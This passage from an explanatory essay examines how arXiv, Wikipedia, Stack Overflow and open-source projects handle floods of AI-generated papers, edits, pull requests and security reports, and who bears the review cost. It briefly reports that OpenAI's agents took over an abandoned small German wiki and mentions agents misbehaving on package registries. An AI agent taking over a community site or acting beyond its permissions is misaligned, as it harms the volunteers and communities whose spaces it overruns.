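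According to Library Learning Space (2026), Wijers said the January rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. The rule shifts some of the moderators' work to other scientists. One computer scientist asks strangers for a full draft and runs it through an AI review before deciding whether to endorse them.

Endorsement is hardest on people without academic colleagues. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability to arXiv in January and asking for an accommodation. Support staff replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that they kept no list of endorsers beyond what the site shows. The researcher had proposed that arXiv review such papers itself through a provisional route. This would be fairer to outsiders, but it would return some of the hardest cases to the moderators. We can't tell from one complaint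 how many good authors the rule keeps out. Newcomers are also allowed to write to endorsers they don't know, as long as they don't mass-email them.

### What the one-year ban can catch

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Examples include references to nonexistent papers and leftover chatbot text, such as an offer to make changes or an instruction to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

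Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that after the ban, authors must get their papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. arXiv seems somewhat more lenient in practice. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv requires this in some cases and typically stops after three papers.

Co-authors generally share responsibility for a paper, unless somebody added their names without asking. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

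The ban is narrow enough that moderators don't have to decide whether AI wrote a paper. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, but a person can confirm that a cited work doesn't exist or that an instruction was left in the text. Either is much better evidence than a detector's score.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, including Ginsparg, measured how common invented references had become in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). They looked up the references in about 1.5 million arXiv papers from January 2020 to August 2025. Even before language models became common, some references matched no known work because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimated that about 3,350 invented references a month were appearing on arXiv by August 2025.

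The researchers also examined 30,981 papers that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in rejected papers as in accepted ones. But because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through. Moderators were not systematically checking reference lists, so this estimate shows how much the old process missed rather than how well the ban works.

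Few of the affected papers looked wholly fake. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. At 24,000 papers a month, a 3.6-point rise is nearly 900 more papers each month.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that judging thousands of cases a year and answering appeals would be onerous, while punishing only a few would give authors little reason to stop. If arXiv could handle 50 cases a month, an invented figure, an offender's chance of a ban would be about one in 17. That might still deter careless authors, because losing access for a year is serious and checking one's own references is easy. It would do less to deter someone who produces fake papers for a living and can use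 another name.

Zhao and colleagues' method estimates the total number of invented references, but it can't establish that any particular unmatched reference is invented. Before banning someone, a moderator therefore has to rule out a garbled title or a source that the databases don't cover.

The ban can't catch a paper with real references and an empty argument, or one with fabricated data and no leftover chatbot text. Zhao and colleagues think authors cite real papers for claims those papers don't make more often than they cite papers that don't exist. Obvious signs may also become rarer. Sigurðsson says that arXiv's tools don't stay useful for long because AI models improve and users react to its measures.

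Sending authors to journals doesn't solve this problem either. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Peer reviewers may catch weak arguments that moderators would miss, but they evidently don't check every reference.

The ban is most likely to affect beginners. Last-named authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Small teams also cited invented references more often. Inexperience is a reason to give first offenders a fair hearing, though checking that a reference exists doesn't take much experience.

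### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. Previously, moderators decided for themselves whom to slow down, according to Gault (2026). 闻乐 (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards the two, and that a separate limit from 2024 allows nobody more than three active submissions at once.

Dietterich told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers, which could delay other people's good papers by days or weeks. If he is right, the limit is well targeted, since most researchers don't write two papers a month. Counting rejected papers toward the limit also gives authors a reason to send their best work first.

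The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so large collaborations can have different members submit, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. A productive researcher who works alone doesn't have that option.

Avasthi objects that arXiv's submission limit ties the pace of published science to the time its volunteers can spare. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and the limit applies equally to their good papers and to other people's poor ones. This is a drawback, but without a limit the good papers would wait in a longer queue. arXiv calls the rule a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

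### Wikipedia's clean-up

Wikipedia's volunteers mostly have to deal with AI-written text after it appears. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete a page immediately if it contains clear signs that nobody checked a language model's output, such as remarks addressed to the chatbot's user or references that can't exist. Editors normally discuss a disputed deletion for a week.

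Wikipedia has since tightened its rules on writing with language models. In November 2025 editors adopted a guideline against using them to generate new articles from scratch, and in March 2026 they extended it to generating or rewriting text in existing articles. Editors may still use a model to tidy their own prose or help with a translation, provided they check the result. Williams says that Wikipedia prohibited nearly all AI-assisted contributions because so many were unacceptable.

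A group of Wikipedia volunteers called WikiProject AI Cleanup has been finding and removing bad AI-written text since late 2023. Its members maintain a public list of signs, such as inflated claims about a subject's importance, formatting that chatbots use and Wikipedia doesn't, and web addresses that contain a chatbot's tag. Such a tag is strong evidence that someone used a chatbot. The volunteers warn against treating stylistic signs as proof, and pompous phrasing is weak evidence because people wrote that way before chatbots existed.

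The best-known estimate of AI's share of new articles relies on old data, from August 2024. Researchers at Princeton ran two detectors on English articles created that month, each set to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. One flagged just over 5%. Subtracting the expected false alarms leaves about 4%, though the true share could be higher because detectors also miss some AI text.

### Why edit histories help

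Wikipedia saves every version of an article and records which account made each change. Anyone can compare two versions and restore the older one in seconds. An editor who finds a bad edit can open a list of the other edits from the same account and check those too.

An overzealous editor's mistakes are just as easy to correct. Someone else can put back a good paragraph, and an administrator can restore a deleted article. Editors can therefore act on weaker evidence than arXiv should require before banning someone for a year.

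Wikipedia editors can undo a bad edit quickly, but they may take a long time to notice it. An apparently AI-written article about an Ottoman fortress that never existed stayed up for most of 2023. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students write Wikipedia articles, examined new articles that the AI detector Pangram had flagged. Only about 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds contained claims that the cited sources didn't support. Finding those unsupported claims can be slow because someone has to read the sources.

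Somebody also has to watch for bad edits. On an abandoned wiki, like the small German one that OpenAI's agents took over in May 2026, they may stay because nobody is there to undo them.

### Stack Overflow's ban and strike

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, acted long before arXiv or Wikipedia. On 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers written with the chatbot. Users had already posted thousands of them. Many were wrong, but often only a careful reader who knew the subject could tell.

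Researchers at Purdue University later put 517 of the site's questions to ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. In a small experiment, participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time and missed the errors in 39% of its incorrect answers. Models have improved a lot since, so accuracy is a much weaker reason for a ban today, but someone still has to test any answer that the person posting it hasn't tested.

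In May 2023 the company that runs the site told moderators to stop removing answers and suspending users solely because they suspected AI use. It argued that detectors were unreliable and that moderators were punishing honest contributors. The moderators objected that they could no longer enforce the ban, and that the instructions they received privately went further than the company's public statement.

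On 5 June, many moderators and other volunteers across the company's network of sites went on strike. Among other things, they stopped running a bot that caught spam. The strike ended in August, after the company agreed to let moderators remove AI-written answers again, based on agreed signs.

The company was right to distrust the detectors of 2023, but it relied on volunteers to enforce its rules and changed those rules without their support. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, handled a similar dispute better in June 2025, when it paused a trial of AI-written article summaries soon after editors objected.

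### Too few questions

Stack Overflow's larger problem since then has been a shortage of questions. Programmers asked roughly 200,000 a month in the mid-2010s and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025.

Activity on Stack Overflow was declining before ChatGPT, and users had long complained that the site was unfriendly to beginners. To separate ChatGPT's effect from these older problems, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. The votes that posts received hardly changed, which suggests that the site was losing good posts as well as trivial ones.

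Banning AI-written answers can reduce the number of bad answers that volunteers must check, but it can't bring back programmers who now ask a chatbot instead. The fall in questions isn't good evidence that the flood of AI answers drove people away, because programmers would have had reason to switch to chatbots even if every answer on the site had been excellent.

Wikipedia has also lost readers. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen about 8% from a year earlier, and attributed the drop partly to AI systems and search engines answering people directly. This could reduce the number of new editors, because Wikipedia finds them among its readers.

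### Who checks, and who can undo a mistake

| Site | Who reviews | When | If bad work gets in | If reviewers reject good work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Volunteer experts, helped by staff and software | Before publication | arXiv can mark the paper as withdrawn, but it remains part of the record | The author can appeal, but loses time |
| Wikipedia | Any editor, with administrators handling deletions | Mostly after publication | Any editor can restore an earlier version | Another editor or an administrator can restore it |
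| Stack Overflow | Users who vote, and moderators | After publication | Users can vote it down, and moderators can delete it | Moderators can restore it |

arXiv has the most to gain from checking first, because researchers cite its papers and it treats them as a permanent record. But this also makes it the easiest of the three for a flood to slow down.

arXiv could not simply copy Wikipedia's approach, since a paper belongs to its authors and strangers can't rewrite it. It could borrow the idea of making penalties easier to reverse, for example by holding a suspect paper while its author explains a missing reference and banning only those who can't.

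### Using AI and failing to check it

Good work made with AI arrives in the same queues as the junk. Williams, a critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI is helping people make useful and even groundbreaking contributions, including new results in mathematics. Ginsparg considers many uses harmless, such as correcting the prose of researchers writing in a second language.

arXiv even depends on such help. Since 11 February 2026, it has required an English version of every paper, partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read. Physics Today reports that the availability of free translation software clinched the decision. Authors must disclose significant use of AI tools and take full responsibility for the result, so the one-year ban punishes a failure to check and leaves careful users alone.

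Wikipedia's fast deletions follow the same principle, but its general rule now forbids most AI-written text, even if the editor has checked it. Wikipedia has more reason to be strict than arXiv because many of its editors use pseudonyms, while an arXiv paper has named authors who can lose their standing. Other volunteers also have to maintain the text that Wikipedia editors leave behind.

The strict rule excludes some good paragraphs, though probably fewer than its wording suggests. Editors will mostly enforce it against people who didn't check their text, because someone who checks every claim against its source and rewrites the clumsy parts will leave few signs of AI use.

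## Who pays for the defences, and what happens to newcomers?

arXiv and Wikipedia can each set one rule for a whole site. Open-source projects make their own rules, and the people who enforce them are often volunteers. Two studies from 2026 measured how the flood has affected these projects. One compared pull requests in 2025 with those of earlier years, and the other counted the pull requests that maintainers themselves had called junk.

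### More pull requests, fewer accepted

Afroz and colleagues collected the pull requests and issues (bug reports and requests) of 294 popular GitHub projects from January 2023 to December 2025, more than two million in all. They left out accounts marked as bots.

By 2025 AI coding tools had reached practically every project, so the researchers had no comparison group. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, projected them into 2025, and treated the gap between the projection and the real figures as the likely effect of AI.

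| Contributors | Pull requests, against projection | Extra pull requests a week | Share merged, against projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.8% | 520 | −1.1% |
| People who contributed more than once | +6.9% | 497 | −3.5% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% | 25 | −18.2% |

The 18.2% is a relative fall. Maintainers merged roughly 41% of one-time contributors' pull requests, when the model projected about half.

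One-time contributors sent hardly any of the extra pull requests. Kibana, Elastic's data tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, a rise equal to about a third of the total excess. Much of the excess may therefore have come from regular developers who write more code with AI. But repeat contributors also include anyone who sent more than one junk pull request.

Other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth, could explain part of the gap. Afroz and colleagues tested the model by pretending that the change had come in January 2024, a date at which a sound method should find no effect. The model found none for pull requests but did find one for issues, so the study is weak evidence about issues. The researchers ran this test only on the overall figures, not on the 18.2%.

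The projections are also somewhat inconsistent. The merge rate fell by 3.5% in one group and 18.2% in the other but by only 1.1% overall, which is odd because the mix of the two groups hardly changed. One-time contributors probably found it harder to get work accepted in 2025, but exactly how much their merge rate fell is uncertain.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

"AI slop" is the common name for low-quality AI-generated work. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label used that term or a similar one. They found 1,786 after removing 173 false matches by hand. The earliest was from July 2024. There were 62 in January 2026, and more than 320 in each of May, June and July.

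Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Together they accounted for 42% of the total. Half of the affected repositories had fewer than five.

This could mean that the flood hits a few projects very hard and spares the rest, or that few maintainers bother with labels. A project that closes bad pull requests without comment, deletes them or no longer accepts any would not show up in the search. Seven of the pull requests disappeared from GitHub before the researchers finished reading them. Both 1,786 and 76 are therefore minimums, and the true numbers could be many times higher.

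Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests were low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. But these were guesses, and the question counted good AI-written code together with bad. Neither the labels nor the survey gives a good estimate of how much junk an ordinary project receives.

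If the flood really is this uneven, settings that each project can turn on make more sense than one strict rule for all of GitHub.

Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the closures or labels, and 339 of those cases were in two busy projects, Transformers and Click. The most common stated reasons were breaking the project's AI rules (141 cases), making nonsensical changes (122) and simply looking AI-generated (117). Software could check for some of the other problems, such as code that failed to build (42) or came without proof of testing (67).

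Rejecting pull requests because they look AI-generated is worrying for newcomers, who have no track record to counter a maintainer's hunch. The Transformers project also uses a bot that treats a new GitHub account as a warning sign, though most real beginners have new accounts. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which suggests few mistakes, but a beginner whose first pull request is rejected this way may just leave without protesting.

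### What maintainers would do

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and drew up a list of 11 responses to the flood. They then asked 229 people who work on open source how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Response | Effort for the project | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated tests and checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unreviewed | Low | 71% |
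| Make contributors show that they understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Require people to disclose AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask about a change's purpose or permission before reviewing it | Medium | 62% |
| Fit AI rules to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions by signs such as account age | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's plan before, or instead of, the code | High | 43% |
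| Require verified identity or endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share the sorting among more people | High | 34% |

The four responses that take the most effort are the four least popular, and the least popular is the only one that would add human reviewers. Some respondents may dislike identity checks on principle, but others may just not want to run them, and the survey can't distinguish between these reasons.

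The survey covers people already involved in open source who chose to answer, so it leaves out the newcomers whom these measures would turn away. People may also act differently from how they say they would. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers already used AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for bugs. These uses are more modest than having AI decide which contributions a person sees.

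Another survey is more encouraging for newcomers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries, who mostly did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if a person had explained and tested it, answered questions about it and would maintain it afterwards. With newcomers, they cared more about how the person took part in the review than about their profile. However, part of the survey used invented scenarios, and tired maintainers with many pull requests waiting may be less patient.

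### GitHub's limits and the closed projects

GitHub has let projects turn off outside pull requests since February 2026. On 17 June, it also began letting them cap the number of pull requests each outsider can have open (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). In August, it let organisations set the cap once instead of separately in each repository (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). The cap counts pull requests opened by a person's AI agent as that person's own, but excludes drafts.

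The cap suits projects that get too many pull requests from the same few people. A maintainer of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had been sending many near-identical pull requests. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature and published no figures comparing the amount of junk before and after the cap.

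Limiting how many pull requests each person can open does less when the slop comes from many people. Raskin and colleagues found an average of about 16 people submitting labelled slop per affected repository, or about 1,200 author-project pairs in total. Even if every project had allowed each person only one pull request ever, about 1,200 of the 1,786 labelled pull requests would still have arrived.

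Some projects have gone further. Ghostty, whose creator wrote the Vouch tool, switched to accepting code by invitation. Creative Commons, the non-profit known for its copyright licences, stopped accepting AI-generated code in December 2025, as it explained in *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025). Its ban still lets strangers contribute, but it depends on their honesty. Afroz and colleagues read a mailing list for open-source mentors and found that one organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. Another had stopped assigning issues to people, and several Python groups were taking a year off because of burnout.

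Losing mentors may do more harm than the blocks. Mentors exist to help beginners, and beginners can't bring them back by submitting honest work.

### Can a project do without strangers?

Projects can have good reasons to refuse outside contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an earlier study which found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits (recorded changes). A project that turned them all away would lose very little code. SQLite, a database found on most phones, has long published its code without accepting changes from the public, and it is highly dependable. Some maintainers may also have to choose between refusing contributions and quitting.

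Afroz and colleagues call closing a "rigidity trap" because it protects current reviewers by cutting off the people who would replace them. GitHub also acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

The length of the closure matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project gets 50 newcomers a year and that one in 100 becomes a maintainer after four years. If the project closes to newcomers for a year, it loses half a future maintainer on average. If it closes permanently, it loses one every two years, but nobody notices until the fifth year because people who joined before the closure are still becoming maintainers until then.

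Some projects can pay to replace maintainers who leave. SQLite, for example, pays its developers with money from companies that use it. Most volunteer projects can't do that, and their next maintainer is probably someone who has yet to send a first small fix. A short closure is a reasonable way for these projects to recover, but a permanent one relies on new maintainers turning up anyway. Most of the recent closures are less than a year old, so it is too early to know whether they will.

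Afroz and colleagues prefer asking newcomers to show they have engaged with the project, for example by explaining why a change is needed and which alternatives failed. Genuine users should find this easy, though the researchers expect AI agents to get better at it.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's rules

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. Each herder gains by adding another animal while all share the damage, so they ruin the land. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) see the same "tragedy of the commons" in code projects. Copying code doesn't use it up, but reviewing a contribution uses up the reviewer's time, while the contributor gets the benefit.

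The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that many real commons, such as fisheries and alpine pastures, had lasted for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Hardin's story didn't fit them because his pasture was open to everyone, whereas they belonged to communities with limited membership that made their own rules. A registry where anyone can publish in seconds is closer to Hardin's pasture, and a code project with maintainers is closer to the commons Ostrom studied.

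Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting commons tend to meet. These commons have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, and a way for the people affected to change those rules. Members watch for abuse, punish it lightly at first, and can settle disputes easily. Outside authorities respect their right to organise, and larger commons have several layers of self-government.

Baltes and colleagues turn each condition into advice. They would set the boundary by what is submitted rather than who submits it. Every contributor, whether or not they used AI, would say what they had checked and how, and supply evidence such as a test. For a bug fix, software could check that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Maintainers would ask for more evidence when a change is risky or reviewers are short of time. They would first return incomplete work and restrict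 people only for repeated violations. A contributor who felt wronged could appeal to a named maintainer.

This is a better boundary than membership because a stranger with a good fix can cross it on the first day. An automated test also takes up no reviewer time. But it can't show whether anyone wants the change, and pointless changes were among the most common complaints about the slop that Raskin and colleagues studied.

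Gradual punishment is the hardest of Ostrom's conditions to apply here. A warning matters to herders in an alpine village because they have to live with their neighbours for decades. Most of the 1,074 authors in Raskin and colleagues' data appear only once, so a warning means little to them. Gradual punishment would work better on a project's regular contributors, who want to stay.

### The enclosure argument

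Williams thinks Hardin's story is historically misleading. England's common lands disappeared mainly because landowners fenced them off and made them private property between about 1600 and 1800, a process historians call enclosure. Williams argues that AI companies are starting something similar with shared knowledge. They turn work that millions of people gave away into private wealth, and their products let users overwhelm the volunteers who decide what to accept.

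Williams accepts that the comparison with enclosure has limits. Villagers lose the use of a field when it is fenced, but training a model on Wikipedia doesn't remove any articles. Stack Overflow supports the argument better, because people now ask chatbots instead and the site gets few new questions for others to learn from. The claim that volunteers are overwhelmed is stronger, because reviewers do run out of time. However, most of the junk comes from users, not AI companies, and the flood of Indonesian-named packages on npm showed no sign of AI use.

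Williams also considers the reply that AI companies resemble sellers of fertiliser, who help the commons grow more. AI's new mathematical results and the real flaws it has found in open-source code support that comparison. Williams answers that the sellers want fortunes, while the people who tend the commons mostly aren't working for profit. This argument about fairness raises the practical question of who should pay for the checking, but it doesn't give projects a reason to shut out newcomers, who have not enclosed anything.

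### When the reports are correct

Maintainers can discard junk reports, but they can't ignore a correct report of a security flaw, because an attacker with the same AI model may find the flaw too.

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and each report can take two to eight hours of unpaid work. At that rate, 200 reports would take one person 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work.

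Python's figures show how the work has grown. Python had fewer than 20 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws) a year until 2024 and just over 20 in 2025, according to hugovk's *Security* (2026). It passed 20 again early in 2026, and Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation projected about 65 for the whole year. The often-repeated tripling is therefore a projection from roughly a third of a year. In November, the Python Software Foundation's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026) still put reports and CVEs at three to four times the number a year before, citing a talk from earlier in 2026.

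Incoming reports rose more. Python's security team received 41 through GitHub in all of 2025 and 175 in the first half of 2026. Some people had switched from email to GitHub, but email discussions rose too. Only a small share of these reports became CVEs. The team treated many of the others as ordinary bugs and closed many as neither bugs nor vulnerabilities, and the published count doesn't include that work.

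Duplicate reports add to the work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that they had made the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable", Baltes and colleagues report.

In Anthropic's search for flaws, checking and fixing have fallen far behind discovery. By 22 May 2026 its Mythos model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects. Outside security firms had checked 1,900 and confirmed 90.8% of those, but only 97 had been fixed (Help Net Security, *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 2026). By 2 November Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic's public dashboard, 2026), though projects may have fixed more than it knows about. It had lowered some of its totals after finding that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

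These reports also leave less time for newcomers. According to *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's security team is also its core team, six people who are not paid for the role. Version 8.23.0, released in October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and the team brought it forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious. In May, Stenberg had described the reports as urgent work that takes priority over everything else in the project (quoted in Willison, 2026). Reading a beginner's first patch therefore has to wait.

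AI companies can reduce the load by sending reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends its unreviewed reports only to projects that have asked for them. Sending a tested fix with the report also helps. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). Somebody still has to review each fix, but that should often be quicker than writing one.

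### Who pays

Companies own or run some of the big registries. Microsoft owns npm through GitHub, and Sonatype runs Maven Central. PyPI and RubyGems depend on non-profits that have to raise money.

In September 2025 several organisations behind this infrastructure published an open letter saying that open infrastructure is not free. The signatories included the Python Software Foundation, the Rust Foundation, Sonatype and Packagist, which runs the main PHP registry. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, they warned that large volunteer-run projects could not be sustained unless the companies that rely on them helped to pay.

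Most users of open-source software pay nothing, and funding is very uneven. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million, though businesses worldwide run Apache's software. A Harvard Business School paper that Zorz mentions estimates that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

AI companies have begun to contribute. Anthropic is giving the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security but also for its general work, according to an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. The money pays for a security developer, hired in November, whose job includes helping with the growing number of reports. OpenAI paid for an outside audit of Python's website and release process (Python Software Foundation, *Mitigated API authentication bypass for python.org download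 metadata*, 2026). A donation from Anthropic also made possible the scanning programme described in the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*.

These gifts are useful but small compared with the work involved. If each of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic disclosed took a maintainer two to eight hours (Robinson's range), the total would be 10,000 to 41,000 hours, or $1 million to $4 million of other people's time at an assumed $100 an hour. The reports are worth a lot to the public, and outside firms check many of them first, which should save maintainers some effort. But the companies whose models find the flaws have a stronger duty than most users to help pay for fixing them.

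Gifts can also stop, and Anthropic's commitment lasts two years. A foundation that depends on one AI company may also find it awkward to criticise that company's agents when they misbehave on the foundation's registry. Registries would be safer with steady payments from many large users. They could charge companies that download packages in very large quantities and keep publishing free, so newcomers would pay nothing. Unlike a fee for each submission, this would not deter a flood, but it would pay for people to deal with one.

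Most of the recent money is for security, but newcomers would gain more if somebody paid experienced people to review strangers' pull requests. Only 34% of the practitioners in Afroz and colleagues' survey expected to spread that work among more people, partly because a project needs people with the time and skill to do it. Baltes and colleagues suggest that companies let their developers spend working hours on reviews for the projects the companies depend on. If a company with 100 programmers gave each of them one hour a month, they could review 400 pull requests a month at 15 minutes each.
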